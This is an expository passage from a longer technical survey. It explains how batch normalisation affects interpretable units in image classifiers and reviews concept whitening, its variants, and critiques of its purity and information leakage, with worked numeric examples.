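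Images in a mini-batch share one loss formula if they all have the same label. Zhou, Shen and colleagues created this condition by training VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only one class in each mini-batch. They then made two-dimensional plots of the features just before the final layer. Features from the networks with batch normalisation were much less clustered by class than features from networks with layer normalisation or, for VGG, with no normalisation. The comparison is based on these plots rather than a numerical score.

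*Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018) points out that batch normalisation makes each image's activations depend on the other images in its batch, which suggests an intuitive reason for the problem. If every image in the batch shows a frog, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what frogs have in common.

The problem eases when a mini-batch contains different labels. BN then blocks only the average derivatives, while each image's deviation from that average still reaches the earlier layers. ResNets and DenseNets trained with BN on mixed batches formed clear clusters. This probably explains the apparent conflict with Potgieter and colleagues, who used BN in ordinary training. Blocked derivatives are also unlikely to have caused the AlexNet result, since ordinary batches of scene photographs contain many different labels.

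### From shared activity to human concepts

None of these experiments scores units against human concepts. The closest equivalent in the modular addition network is a unit's frequency, because each frequency has a clear role in the known algorithm. Sager and colleagues measured how much of the strength of a unit's incoming weights lay at its strongest frequency. When they equalised the gradients, this share rose from 67% to 88% on average, while participation rose from about 0.60 to 0.99, so units became more specialised even as more of them took part. They do not report the same measurement for BN, but the result shows that a network can spread a computation over more units without making them less specialised.

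Spreading activity across units is therefore an incomplete explanation. If BN only brought unused units back into use, a layer would have more units that could match different concepts, and the number of unique detectors might rise, as it did when Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For the number to fall, the units must either match concepts less well or duplicate each other more.

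Network Dissection could distinguish these possibilities in a matched set of convolutional networks. If BN makes units duplicate each other, the number of unique detectors should fall while the total holds steady. If BN blurs the units, both numbers should fall. Measuring participation in the same networks would show whether either change accompanies more even use of the units.

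## Concept whitening

Engineers who want interpretable units can replace BN with another layer, even without knowing how BN affects those units. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced the best-known substitute, concept whitening (CW). CW removes the correlations between a layer's channels, then rotates the channels so that a few respond to concepts chosen in advance, such as "bed" or "airplane". Labelled images of these concepts guide the rotation, and they can come from a different dataset than the one the network learns to classify.

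### Why different concepts can look alike

Chen and colleagues were addressing a problem with methods that search a trained network for concepts, not trying to restore the detectors that Bau and colleagues had found missing under BN. One of these methods, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images of a concept from its activations for other images. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest represents the concept. This works well only if different concepts have clearly different directions, which ordinary training does not ensure.

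Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose that images of beds average (10, 9) on a layer's two channels, images of airplanes average (9, 10) and all images together average (9.5, 9.5). The similarity of the two concepts is 180/181, or about 0.99, because both are far from zero. Once the layer subtracts the overall average, beds are at (0.5, −0.5) and airplanes at (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions.

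BN does this centring and gives each channel a variance of 1, but it leaves correlations in place. If two standardised channels have a correlation of 0.8, their activations form a long, narrow cloud, with a variance of 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. Beds at (2, 1) and airplanes at (1, 2) have a similarity of 0.8. Whitening shrinks the cloud along its length and stretches it across its width until the variance is 1 in every direction. In this example, that puts the two concepts at right angles.

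Two concepts can remain close after whitening, because whitening equalises the variances of all the images together, regardless of where any particular concept lies.

### Centring and whitening

CW takes the place of a single BN layer. For a mini-batch of n images and a layer with d channels, each with a map of h by w positions, it works as follows:

1. Treat every position in every image as a separate sample. This turns the maps into a matrix Z with d rows and h·w·n columns.
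2. Subtract each channel's mean, μ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the d channels.
4. Multiply by the ZCA whitening matrix, W = Σ^(−1/2).
5. Multiply by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix that the network learns from the concept images.
6. Put the results back into d maps of the original size.

The layer's output is QᵀW(Z − μ). At test time, the layer uses averages of μ and W over the training batches, much as BN does with its means and variances.

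Calculating W exactly requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Σ, which graphics processors compute slowly. Chen and colleagues adapted a faster approximation from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*. It first divides Σ by its trace, the sum of the channels' variances, so that no eigenvalue of the result Σ_N exceeds 1. Starting from the identity matrix P₀ = I, it then repeats Newton's iteration,

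P_k = ½(3P_{k−1} − P_{k−1}³ Σ_N)

and finally divides the last P by the square root of the trace to get W.

The two standardised channels from the discussion of rotation, with a correlation of 0.6, have a variance of 1.6 along one diagonal and 0.4 along the other. The iteration brings both variances to 1 at different speeds.

| Rounds of Newton's iteration | Variance along the wide direction | Variance along the narrow direction |
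|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues see the slower progress along directions with very little variance as an advantage, because a small batch gives poor estimates of these directions and a fixed number of rounds leaves them largely unchanged.

Unlike BN, CW mixes the channels even at test time. With μ, W and Q fixed, it applies the same matrix at every position, which is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution. CW's test-time arithmetic can change a unit's Network Dissection label, which BN's can do only in rare cases.

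### Reducing a map to one number

Learning Q requires comparing how strongly different images activate an axis, but each axis produces a whole map per image. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of reducing a map to one activation: its mean, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, and the mean after max-pooling, which divides the map into blocks and keeps the highest value in each.

A 4 by 4 map with a single 8 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 0.5, and so does a map with 0.5 everywhere, so the mean does not distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. Their maxima are 8 and 0.5, but the maximum does not take the rest of the image into account. Max-pooling in 2 by 2 blocks reduces the first map to 8, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2, while the mean of the second stays at 0.5.

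Chen and colleagues chose this last method because it works both for objects, which usually occupy one part of an image, and for colours or textures, which may cover most of it. Maps in later layers are smaller and have fewer blocks to average, so the method behaves more like a maximum there.

### Choosing the rotation

Whitening leaves the rotation free, so any orthogonal Q is allowed. Its columns q₁, q₂ and so on are the new axes, and the first k of them are for the k chosen concepts. The layer looks for the Q that maximises

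Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀx over the images of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

where x is an image's whitened activation and the sum runs over the k concepts. The constraint keeps every axis at length 1 and at right angles to the others. Without it, the total could grow without limit just by lengthening the axes, and two similar concepts could end up with almost the same axis.

Suppose a layer has two whitened channels. Images of beds average (1, 1) on them and images of airplanes average (−0.2, 0.6). Turning the axes by an angle θ gives q₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) for beds and q₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ) for airplanes. The beds then average cos θ + sin θ on their axis, the airplanes average 0.2 sin θ + 0.6 cos θ on theirs, and the total is

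1.6 cos θ + 1.2 sin θ

This is highest when tan θ = 1.2/1.6, which gives an angle of about 36.9 degrees and the axes q₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and q₂ = (−0.6, 0.8).

| Axes | Beds on the bed axis | Airplanes on the bed axis | Beds on the airplane axis | Airplanes on the airplane axis | Total for the two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| After rotation | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

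Before the rotation, beds activated the airplane axis more than airplanes did. Afterwards, each concept activates its own axis most strongly, but each axis still responds slightly to the other concept. No rotation can remove this overlap completely, because the axes must be 90 degrees apart, while the two averages are only about 63 degrees apart and rotation preserves that angle. The bed axis ends up about 8 degrees from the average bed, and the airplane axis about 18 degrees from the average airplane. The bed axis is closer because the bed average is larger and so has more influence on the total.

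Chen and colleagues place this optimisation in a class of problems that is generally NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, but the objective as written is an easier case. If the concept averages are the first k columns of a matrix M and the remaining columns are zero, the objective equals the trace of QᵀM. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) proves that Q = UVᵀ maximises this trace, where M = UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M, a standard factorisation that computers calculate quickly.

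Max-pooling picks the highest value in each block, and the position of that value depends on Q, so the shortcut's exact formula no longer applies. The activations also change as the network learns, so any exact answer would soon be out of date.

### The Cayley update

CW instead improves Q in small steps. An ordinary gradient step would change the lengths of the axes and the angles between them, so Chen and colleagues used the Cayley transform, which always returns an orthogonal matrix:

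Q_new = (I + ½ηA)⁻¹ (I − ½ηA) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient, whose columns are the negated concept averages, or zero for axes without a concept. In the two-channel example, a step of η = 0.5 from the unrotated axes turns them by 33.4 degrees, and a second step brings them almost exactly to the best angle of 36.9 degrees. The full method searches for η at each update and uses a running average for G to smooth out differences between batches of concept images.

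For most of training, the network learns to classify ordinary images while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the method pauses this training to run a batch of images for each concept through the network and update only Q. Chen and colleagues report no significant slowdown compared with BN, since an update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions.

The concept images therefore determine which direction in the layer's existing activations becomes the "bed" axis, without directly training the filters to recognise beds. If a layer contains little information about a concept, rotating its activations cannot add any.

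### Accuracy after replacing one BN layer

Chen and colleagues took four networks already trained to classify scenes in Places365, replaced one BN layer in each with CW, and trained each network for one more pass through the data. The concept images were objects cropped from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Each of five runs used three concepts chosen at random from the 80 in MS COCO. The figures for CW are averages over the runs and over different positions of the CW layer.

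| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original | Top-1 accuracy, CW | Change in points | Top-5 accuracy, original | Top-5 accuracy, CW | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with BN | 53.6% | 53.3% | −0.3 | 84.2% | 83.8% | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% | −0.6 | 84.6% | 84.2% | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% | +0.2 | 85.1% | 85.2% | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% | +0.2 | 85.2% | 85.6% | +0.4 |

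Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses. All the average differences are small. The two gains don't show that CW improves accuracy, because the paper includes no BN network that received the same extra pass through the data.

Accuracy varied somewhat around these averages, depending on the layer. In ResNet18, top-1 accuracy ranged from 54.0% with CW in several of the early and middle layers to 53.5% with CW in the 16th, one point below the original. Most of the detailed results on concepts come from the 16th layer. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point.

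Accuracy can recover even when ReLU follows the CW layer and later weights cannot undo the rotation. Chen and colleagues trained the layers on both sides of CW, so the filters could adapt to the new axes, whereas Godfrey and colleagues froze the earlier layers.

### How well whitening separates concepts

To test whether whitening separates concepts in practice, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with different versions of the 16th layer and compared images of seven concepts. They averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of images from different concepts, d_ij, and over pairs from the same concept, d_ii. They then calculated the ratio

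d_ij / √(d_ii d_jj)

which is close to 1 when images of different concepts are about as similar as images of the same concept.

| Version of the 16th layer | Average similarity between concepts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BN | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| BN, with extra training to classify the concepts | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| CW | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The extra training gave each concept its own unit and rewarded the network for classifying the concepts from those units, but it barely separated the concepts' directions. A network can therefore learn to tell concepts apart while still representing them in similar directions. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to whiten the layer rather than only train it on concept labels.

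However, the drop from 0.94 to 0.35 is little evidence that single axes match concepts, because the experiment tests the whitening matrix W rather than the rotation Q. Rotation leaves the angle between two activations unchanged, so whitening with a random Q would give about the same ratio, apart from any effect of pooling.

Whitening also appears to have made images of the same concept much less alike. Dividing the average similarity between concepts by the average ratio gives a rough similarity within concepts of 0.79 for BN and 0.14 for CW. Under CW, concepts are better separated relative to their spread, but they do not form tight clusters.

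Chen and colleagues also plotted the correlation between every pair of channels in the 16th layer. Many channels were still strongly correlated after BN, whereas CW removed nearly all the correlation. The output of BN in this ResNet18 was therefore far from white, although the rotation explanation for the missing detectors assumes that BN nearly whitens a layer.

### Concept purity

The purity test comes closer to measuring whether an axis has the intended meaning. Chen and colleagues ranked images by their activation on a concept's axis and calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random image of the concept ranks above a random image of something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tested 14 of the 80 MS COCO concepts, comparing each with the other 79, and trained CW on seven concepts at once.

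The results depend on the depth of the layer and, to a lesser extent, on the method used to reduce the map to a single number. For three of the concepts, the supplement gives the AUC in ResNet18 with each method.

| Concept and layer | Mean | Maximum | Mean of positive values | Mean after max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, 2nd | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Airplane, 16th | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
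| Bed, 2nd | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.692 |
| Bed, 16th | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.906 |
| Person, 2nd | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Person, 16th | 0.918 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.966 |

In the 16th layer, the airplane axis almost always ranks airplanes above other objects, but in the 2nd layer, even the best method ranks something else above a bed about three times in ten.

Chen and colleagues compared these axes with three alternatives from networks without CW: concept directions from TCAV, directions from a similar method called interpretable basis decomposition (IBD), and the best single filter for each concept. Across eight layers, the CW axes generally had the highest AUC. The error bars show variation between parts of the test set, not between repeated training runs.

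The comparison may be slightly unfair to TCAV and IBD. For these methods, the researchers trained classifiers to separate cropped objects from random Places365 scenes, then tested them on crops alone. A classifier could have partly learned to tell crops from whole scenes, which would not help in the test.

The comparison with single filters is more relevant to BN. For each concept, the researchers tried every filter and kept the one with the highest AUC, which favours the original network. The CW axis generally beats even this filter, which is good evidence that CW can give a chosen concept a better unit than the BN network already has.

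AUC does not measure where in the image a unit responds, so a reliable unit can still have a low IoU, like the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020. AUC also uses only one number per map, while later layers receive the whole map. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a small network on the full maps of single CW axes and found that it could identify other concepts with over 95% accuracy.

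### Colour in early layers, objects in later ones

The images that most activate an axis help to explain why purity is lower in early layers. With CW in the 2nd layer of ResNet18, the top images for "airplane" generally had a white or grey object on a blue background. Those for "bed" tended to have warm colours, and those for "person" tended to have dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. With CW in the 16th layer, all of the top ten images for each of these axes showed the axis's concept.

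The concept images only rotate the existing activations, and an early layer has not yet combined colours and edges into objects, so its best direction for "airplane" is whichever simple pattern airplane photographs tend to share. Chen and colleagues treat these patterns as discoveries about how the network builds up a concept. The patterns can also mislead, because the axis is still labelled "airplane" even if it responds to blue skies.

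The pattern also depends on how the researchers reduce each feature map to one number. In the 2nd layer, the "bed" axis corresponded to warm colours with their chosen method, but to boundaries between colours when they used the maximum. The "person" axis corresponded to dense texture when they used the mean. An early axis therefore has no single low-level meaning for CW to reveal.

Similar substitutions could occur in later layers when the scene photographs contained no good examples of a concept. Its axis could then respond to things that look similar, such as wooden slats for "bench" and tents for "umbrella". CW kept the "bus" and "car" axes distinct in both early and late layers, although these concepts might seem easy to confuse. It also worked reasonably well for weather and materials, such as "cold" and "wood".

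To see which part of an image an axis responds to, the researchers covered one patch at a time and looked for the largest drop in activation. The "horse" axis depended on regions resembling legs in the 12th layer and on the body in the 16th. In an image containing both a book and a person, the "book" and "person" axes responded to the correct regions. These are selected examples, but they suggest that some CW axes can locate their concept as well as detect it.

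Chen and colleagues also followed single images through the layers. A photograph of an orange sunset ranked high on the "bed" axis in early layers, probably because of its warm colours, and moved towards "airplane" in later ones, perhaps because of the sky. The researchers replaced only one layer at a time, so each point on this path comes from a separately trained version of the network. The path therefore shows how the image is represented at different depths rather than how one network processed it. Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’* (2020) nevertheless describes it as part of the network's "train of thought".

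Axes in the 16th layer influenced the network's predictions in sensible ways. Chen and colleagues shuffled an axis's values between test images and divided the new classification loss by the original one, so a ratio of 1 means the axis made no difference. The ratio was much higher for the "airplane" axis for the airfield class, and for the "book" axis for the library class, than for the axes of unrelated concepts, which had ratios near 1.

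### The skin lesion case

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a medical task. They trained ResNet18 to classify skin lesions as malignant or not, using 9,058 images from the public ISIC archive. Their two concepts were patients younger than 20 and lesions at least 10 mm wide, both of which the archive already recorded.

Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 71.65% with BN and 72.26% with CW. The test set held a fifth of the images, about 1,800, so chance alone could produce this difference. The "younger than 20" axis was purer than the directions from the other methods, while purity for size was roughly the same across all the methods.

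Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference to the predictions. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, but the 76th axis, which had no assigned concept, mattered most. For the ten images that activated it most, this axis seemed to depend mainly on the border of the lesion. An irregular border is an important warning sign for melanoma, but the archive had no labels for it. In Duke Today, Rudin says the method "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset".

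The interpretation is plausible, but the researchers had no border labels to test it with. They found the 76th axis by measuring its importance and looking at its top images, which can also be done in an ordinary BN network. Whitening may still have helped. When channels are highly correlated, as many were in the BN version of this network, shuffling one can have little effect because others carry much the same information. Uncorrelated axes are less likely to duplicate each other in this way, so their importance is easier to measure.

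### The axes without a concept

CW gives meaning only to the axes with an assigned concept. With seven concepts in a layer of 512 channels, the other 505 axes have no assigned meaning. The alignment objective does not fix their individual directions, since rotating them among themselves leaves its value unchanged. Barton, Le and colleagues note in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* that the network can mix concepts freely along these axes.

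*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, points out that labelling every axis of a 500-unit layer would require example images for 500 concepts, and that loading them all during training would take a long time. CW also makes only one layer easier to understand and does not explain how later layers combine that layer's concepts into a prediction. For continuous properties, someone also has to choose a cut-off, such as the 10 mm for lesions.

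Some concepts also tend to appear together, and this conflicts with the requirement that all channels be uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues give the example of "airplane" and "sky", and acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for some tasks. If the two concepts had a correlation of r, two uncorrelated axes could match them with an average correlation of at most

½(√(1 + r) + √(1 − r))

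The limit is about 0.95 for r = 0.6 and about 0.85 for r = 0.9. The drawback is therefore small for moderately related concepts but grows as they become harder to separate. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlations within groups of related axes while keeping the groups uncorrelated with each other.

### Whether the lost detectors come back

Chen and colleagues did not report Network Dissection counts for their CW networks or for the BN originals. They also did not train any networks without BN, and each CW network keeps BN in all its other layers. Their results therefore do not show that CW reverses the loss of detectors that Bau and colleagues reported in 2017.

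Adding labelled axes would probably not raise CW's count of unique detectors by much. Seven concepts can add at most seven, and fewer if the BN network already has units for beds, people or airplanes. The rest of the count depends on the 505 other axes, which the layer also whitens and may rotate. When Godfrey and colleagues rotated the block outputs of a standard ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell. CW networks can adapt during an extra pass through the data, but their count could still fall even if the chosen axes improve.

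Scoring the chosen and free axes separately would show whether this happens. Adding a network with whitening but no concept labels to the comparison would show how much of any change came from removing correlations. If CW scored higher than BN, the gain could still come from the concepts the researchers supplied rather than from recovering detectors that a network without BN forms on its own.

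## Later concept whitening layers and independent tests

One later experiment includes a network with whitening but no concept labels, although it measured accuracy and did not count detectors. In *Whitening-Aided Learning from Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures for Human Activity Recognition*, Sadeghi Adl and Ahmad (2023) trained a three-layer convolutional network to recognise six activities, such as walking and falling, from radar recordings converted into images. They replaced all three BN layers with either whitening alone or whitening followed by CW's rotation. The dataset has 570 recordings, and each accuracy figure is an average over 30 random splits.

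| Share of recordings used for training | BN | Whitening alone | Whitening and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.98% | 86.22% | 87.67% |
| 50% | 82.54% | 91.59% | 93.05% |
| 80% | 89.76% | 93.34% | 95.21% |

Whitening alone accounts for most of the gain. The rest may come from extra training rather than the rotation, because the rotated networks started as trained whitening networks and then had up to five more passes through the data. The "concepts" were also the six activities being classified, so the rotation used the same labels as the classifier. In a further test on 108 recordings of people who were not in the training data, adding the rotation raised accuracy from 89.81% to 92.59%, a difference of three recordings.

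The gain from whitening was smallest with the most training data. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy on the much larger Places365, though they also replaced only one BN layer at a time.

### Concept-Attention Whitening

The concept images for CW are mostly crops of single objects, but a skin lesion often shows several concepts at once, and doctors rarely have time to outline each one. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) adapted the layer to labels that only state which concepts an image contains.

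Suppose that a lesion has irregular streaks in one region, with whitened activations of (4, 0), and a bluish-white veil in another, with (0, 4). The image is an example of both concepts, and its average over the two regions is (2, 2). Swapping the "streaks" and "veil" axes leaves CW's alignment total at 4, so this image gives no clue about which axis should be which. Concept-Attention Whitening (CAW) tries to solve this by covering the irrelevant regions:

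1. Train a separate network to recognise the concepts from the image labels.
2. At each position, multiply the channels' activations by that network's weights for the concept and add up the products. This gives a rough map of where the concept is.
3. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and keep only the positions above 0.5.
4. Set the whitened activations to zero everywhere else, average them over the image and use the averages to update Q.

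In the example, the averages become (2, 0) for streaks and (0, 2) for the veil. The total is now 4 with the correct axes and 0 with the swapped ones. CAW uses the masks only when choosing Q, so at test time it does the same calculation as CW.

Hou and colleagues replaced one BN layer in a ResNet-18 for Derm7pt, a set of 827 images of moles and melanomas with 12 concepts. They did the same in a ResNet-50 for SkinCon, which has 3,230 images, and used 22 of its concepts. The table shows how well each network diagnosed the disease, averaged over three runs.

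| Dataset and measure | BN | CW | CAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, AUC | 89.48% | 86.50% | 88.60% |
| Derm7pt, accuracy | 84.48% | 83.85% | 84.79% |
| SkinCon, AUC | 80.85% | 79.49% | 80.47% |
| SkinCon, accuracy | 78.85% | 78.28% | 79.00% |

CAW recovers most of the AUC that CW loses, but it doesn't clearly beat BN. The Derm7pt test set has only about 124 images, so CAW's lead in accuracy there amounts to less than half an image. Hou and colleagues state that CAW beats the ordinary BN network on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. It does on Derm7pt, but on SkinCon it scored 77.76% against BN's 77.80%.

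The CAW axes detected concepts with an average AUC of 77.4% on Derm7pt and 78.1% on SkinCon, higher than CW, TCAV or single filters. These values are well below the 90% or more that CW reached for beds, people and airplanes in a late layer. On Derm7pt, the masks raised the average from 74.8% to 77.4%, but random masks raised it to 75.9%, so more than 40% of the improvement didn't require knowing where the concept was. Hou and colleagues suggest that random masks help in the same way as hiding parts of training images, a common method for making networks more robust.

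### Rescue missions and molecules

CW has also replaced BN in networks that do not classify images. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, used it to predict where people would go next in a simulated rescue mission in Minecraft. Their ten concepts included the time elapsed, what the player could see and what the player knew about the mission. Accuracy was 73.0% with BN and 84.0% with CW using all ten concepts, but CW's accuracy fell to 69.2% with seven concepts and 41.2% with three. Starting from a trained BN network raised these last two figures to 77.9% and 54.9%.

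The size of these drops is puzzling, because removing concepts changes only how the layer chooses its rotation, and a rotation loses no information. Unstable training may partly explain it. The paper reports one accuracy for each setting, from a test set of about 15 missions, and includes no network with whitening alone.

In *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023) used concept whitening layers to replace all three BN layers in graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The concepts were chemical properties, such as a molecular weight below 500. Max-pooling needs a grid of positions, which a molecule lacks, so they tried five other ways of reducing an axis's activations to one number.

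The choice made a large difference. One type of network predicted whether a compound can enter the brain with an AUC of 0.89 using BN and between 0.89 and 0.97 using CW. Another type predicted activity against HIV with an AUC of 0.79 using BN and between 0.69 and 0.79 using CW. Proietti and colleagues emphasise the best of the five CW results in each case, which favours CW because the BN network had only one version. One extra pass through the data was enough for Chen and colleagues' scene classifiers but gave very poor results here, so Proietti and colleagues allowed up to 50.

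Two of their concepts overlap heavily: having few nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and having few atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. The network with CW still represented molecules from these two groups similarly, but it separated concepts that were less closely related. This is expected, since whitening does not force any particular pair of concepts apart.

### Information leakage

An axis with a high AUC may still reveal things that its name does not cover, which researchers call information leakage. Suppose that a "bed" axis gives these values:

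| Image | Value on the "bed" axis |
|---|---|
| Bedroom with a bed | 0.95 |
| Youth hostel with a bed | 0.85 |
| Kitchen without a bed | 0.15 |
| Bathroom without a bed | 0.05 |

Every image with a bed ranks above every image without one, so the AUC for beds is 1. But the exact value on this axis also identifies the type of room, and later layers can use that information. Someone who found this axis important for the "youth hostel" class might conclude that the network relies on beds, when it partly relies on the type of room.

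Whitening removes the correlation between axes, but two uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. If one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another takes 1, −2 and 1 on the same images, their correlation is zero, but the first value always determines the second.

Information can also leak through the positions of responses in a map, which the AUC doesn't measure. A single strong response in the top left corner gives the same average after max-pooling as an equally strong response in the bottom right, but a later convolution can produce different outputs for the two.

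Mahinpei and colleagues tested CW on handwritten digits from 1 to 6. Their network decided whether a digit was less than 4, and a CW layer with eight axes replaced the last of its five BN layers. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without an axis. In most trials only one of the two axes reached an AUC above 0.8, so they chose a trial in which both exceeded 0.9. In that trial, their probe (the small network that saw one axis's full map at a time) reached the accuracy of over 95% mentioned earlier for each of the three digits, whichever of the eight axes it saw.

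The result shows that a high AUC does not guarantee a pure axis, but it is weaker evidence about how CW compares with BN. With six digits, always answering "no" to "is it a 1?" would be right about 83% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues do not report the same test on the BN network, and the digits might have been just as easy to predict from that network's maps. In their CW network, only max-pooling and averaging came between the CW layer and the final decision, so the classifier received one number per axis and could not use most of the detail that the probe found. Leakage through the maps is a greater concern when more convolutions follow the CW layer.

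Mahinpei and colleagues also compared the classifier's weights for the two aligned axes. The weights were 0.874 and 0.056, although a 1 and a 2 matter equally for the task. They think this suggests that the weights of a CW network can be misleading. The comparison is weak evidence of leakage, because the other six axes also contributed to the decision and may have supplied the missing information about 2s.

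Leakage also occurs in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then base their decision only on those predictions. The same researchers tested one on telling odd digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" and data that contained no 4s or 5s. The model should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time because the predicted probabilities also reflected the shapes of the other digits. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of training with concept labels.

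### Purity scores for whitened axes

Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that were independent of each other, or nearly so. Real concepts are often related, so an axis for beds should give some information about bedrooms even if it responds only to beds. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed a score that allows for this. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict concept j from the axis for concept i and record its AUC in a table, A. They make a second table, B, in the same way from the true labels. With k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

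OIS = 2‖A − B‖ / k

where ‖A − B‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A score of 0 means that the axes reveal exactly as much about each concept as the labels do.

Suppose there are only two concepts, "bed" and "hostel", and the bed axis predicts "hostel" with an AUC of 0.8, while the true bed labels predict it with an AUC of 0.7. If the tables agree everywhere else, the OIS is 2 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.1. If beds and hostels were unrelated and the axis still had an AUC of 0.8, the labels' AUC would be 0.5 and the OIS would be 0.3.

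Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the score on two artificial sets of values for five concepts. Both sets gave every concept correctly, but in one, small differences in each concept's values also encoded the other four concepts, much like the room types in the bed example. The OIS was 4.7% for the set without this extra information and 22.6% for the set with it, while several older measures of disentanglement barely differed between the two.

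They then compared CW with other methods on three small artificial datasets, training each method from five random starts. Concept bottleneck models had the purest individual concepts. CW's concepts were about as impure as those of methods trained without concept labels, or more so. CW scored even worse when they used the whole maps instead of one number per axis, which supports Mahinpei and colleagues' explanation.

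This is the strongest independent evidence against CW's claim to pure axes, but some features of the test may have disadvantaged the layer. An axis that is bad at recognising its own concept also raises the OIS, so a high score can reflect poor alignment as well as leakage. In one dataset, which contains images of simple shapes, two of the five concepts are whether the shape is in the left or right half of the image and whether it is in the top or bottom half. Reducing a map to one number discards most information about position, so CW could hardly represent these two concepts. Using the whole map would cause the opposite problem, because almost any axis that responds to the shape also shows where it is. The other two datasets have no position concepts, so position can't fully explain the result.

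A second measure, the niche impurity score, measures information about a concept that is spread over several axes. It tests how well axes only weakly correlated with the concept can predict it together. On this score, the methods trained with concept labels did better than the unsupervised methods that learn to compress and reconstruct images. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores.

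Neither score measures which part of an image an axis responds to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that a model can appear pure on both even when it recognises a concept from the wrong region. If every bed in the test images stood beside a lamp, and lamps never appeared elsewhere, an axis that responded only to lamps would pass as a "bed" axis.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not score the units of an ordinary BN network either. So Chen and colleagues' comparison with the best single filter is still the more direct evidence on whether CW improves on BN, even though AUC can miss leakage.

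### Concepts with several axes

Concept whitening gives each concept one axis, which suits an object such as "bed" better than a property such as hue. Hues form a circle, from red through green and blue back to red. If a single axis records the cosine of the hue angle, hues at 60 and 300 degrees both have the value 0.5. A second axis that records the sine separates them, at 0.87 and −0.87.

Some later methods give a concept several axes but do not use a whitening layer. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) needs no concept labels. It clusters a trained network's activations and finds the main directions within each cluster, which together define a concept. Concepts can have different numbers of directions, and one concept's directions need not be at right angles to another's. This avoids CW's difficulty with related concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", but a person still has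 to work out what each cluster means.

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) starts from a chosen concept instead. In one experiment, a small autoencoder compressed colours to four dimensions, and training confined vibrant colours to the first two. Removing those two dimensions eliminated the circle of hues. The task is far simpler than recognising photographs, but the result shows that training can assign a concept to chosen dimensions.

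Reserving two of CW's axes for hue would not be enough to get the same result. CW's objective depends on a concept's average activation, and hues spaced evenly around a circle average to zero in every direction. The layer would need a different objective, such as maximising the average squared length of the activations along the two axes.

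## Corrections to batch normalisation, orthogonal filters and training without it

Concept whitening replaces BN's arithmetic and needs example images of every named concept. Other fixes need no concept labels, and several leave BN in place. In the extended account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues called for ways to keep the benefits of BN "without destroying interpretability". Of the methods below, only concept groups adapt BN to make single units easier to interpret. Researchers designed the others mainly for accuracy, stable training or explanations of whole networks, so any effect on single units is a by-product.

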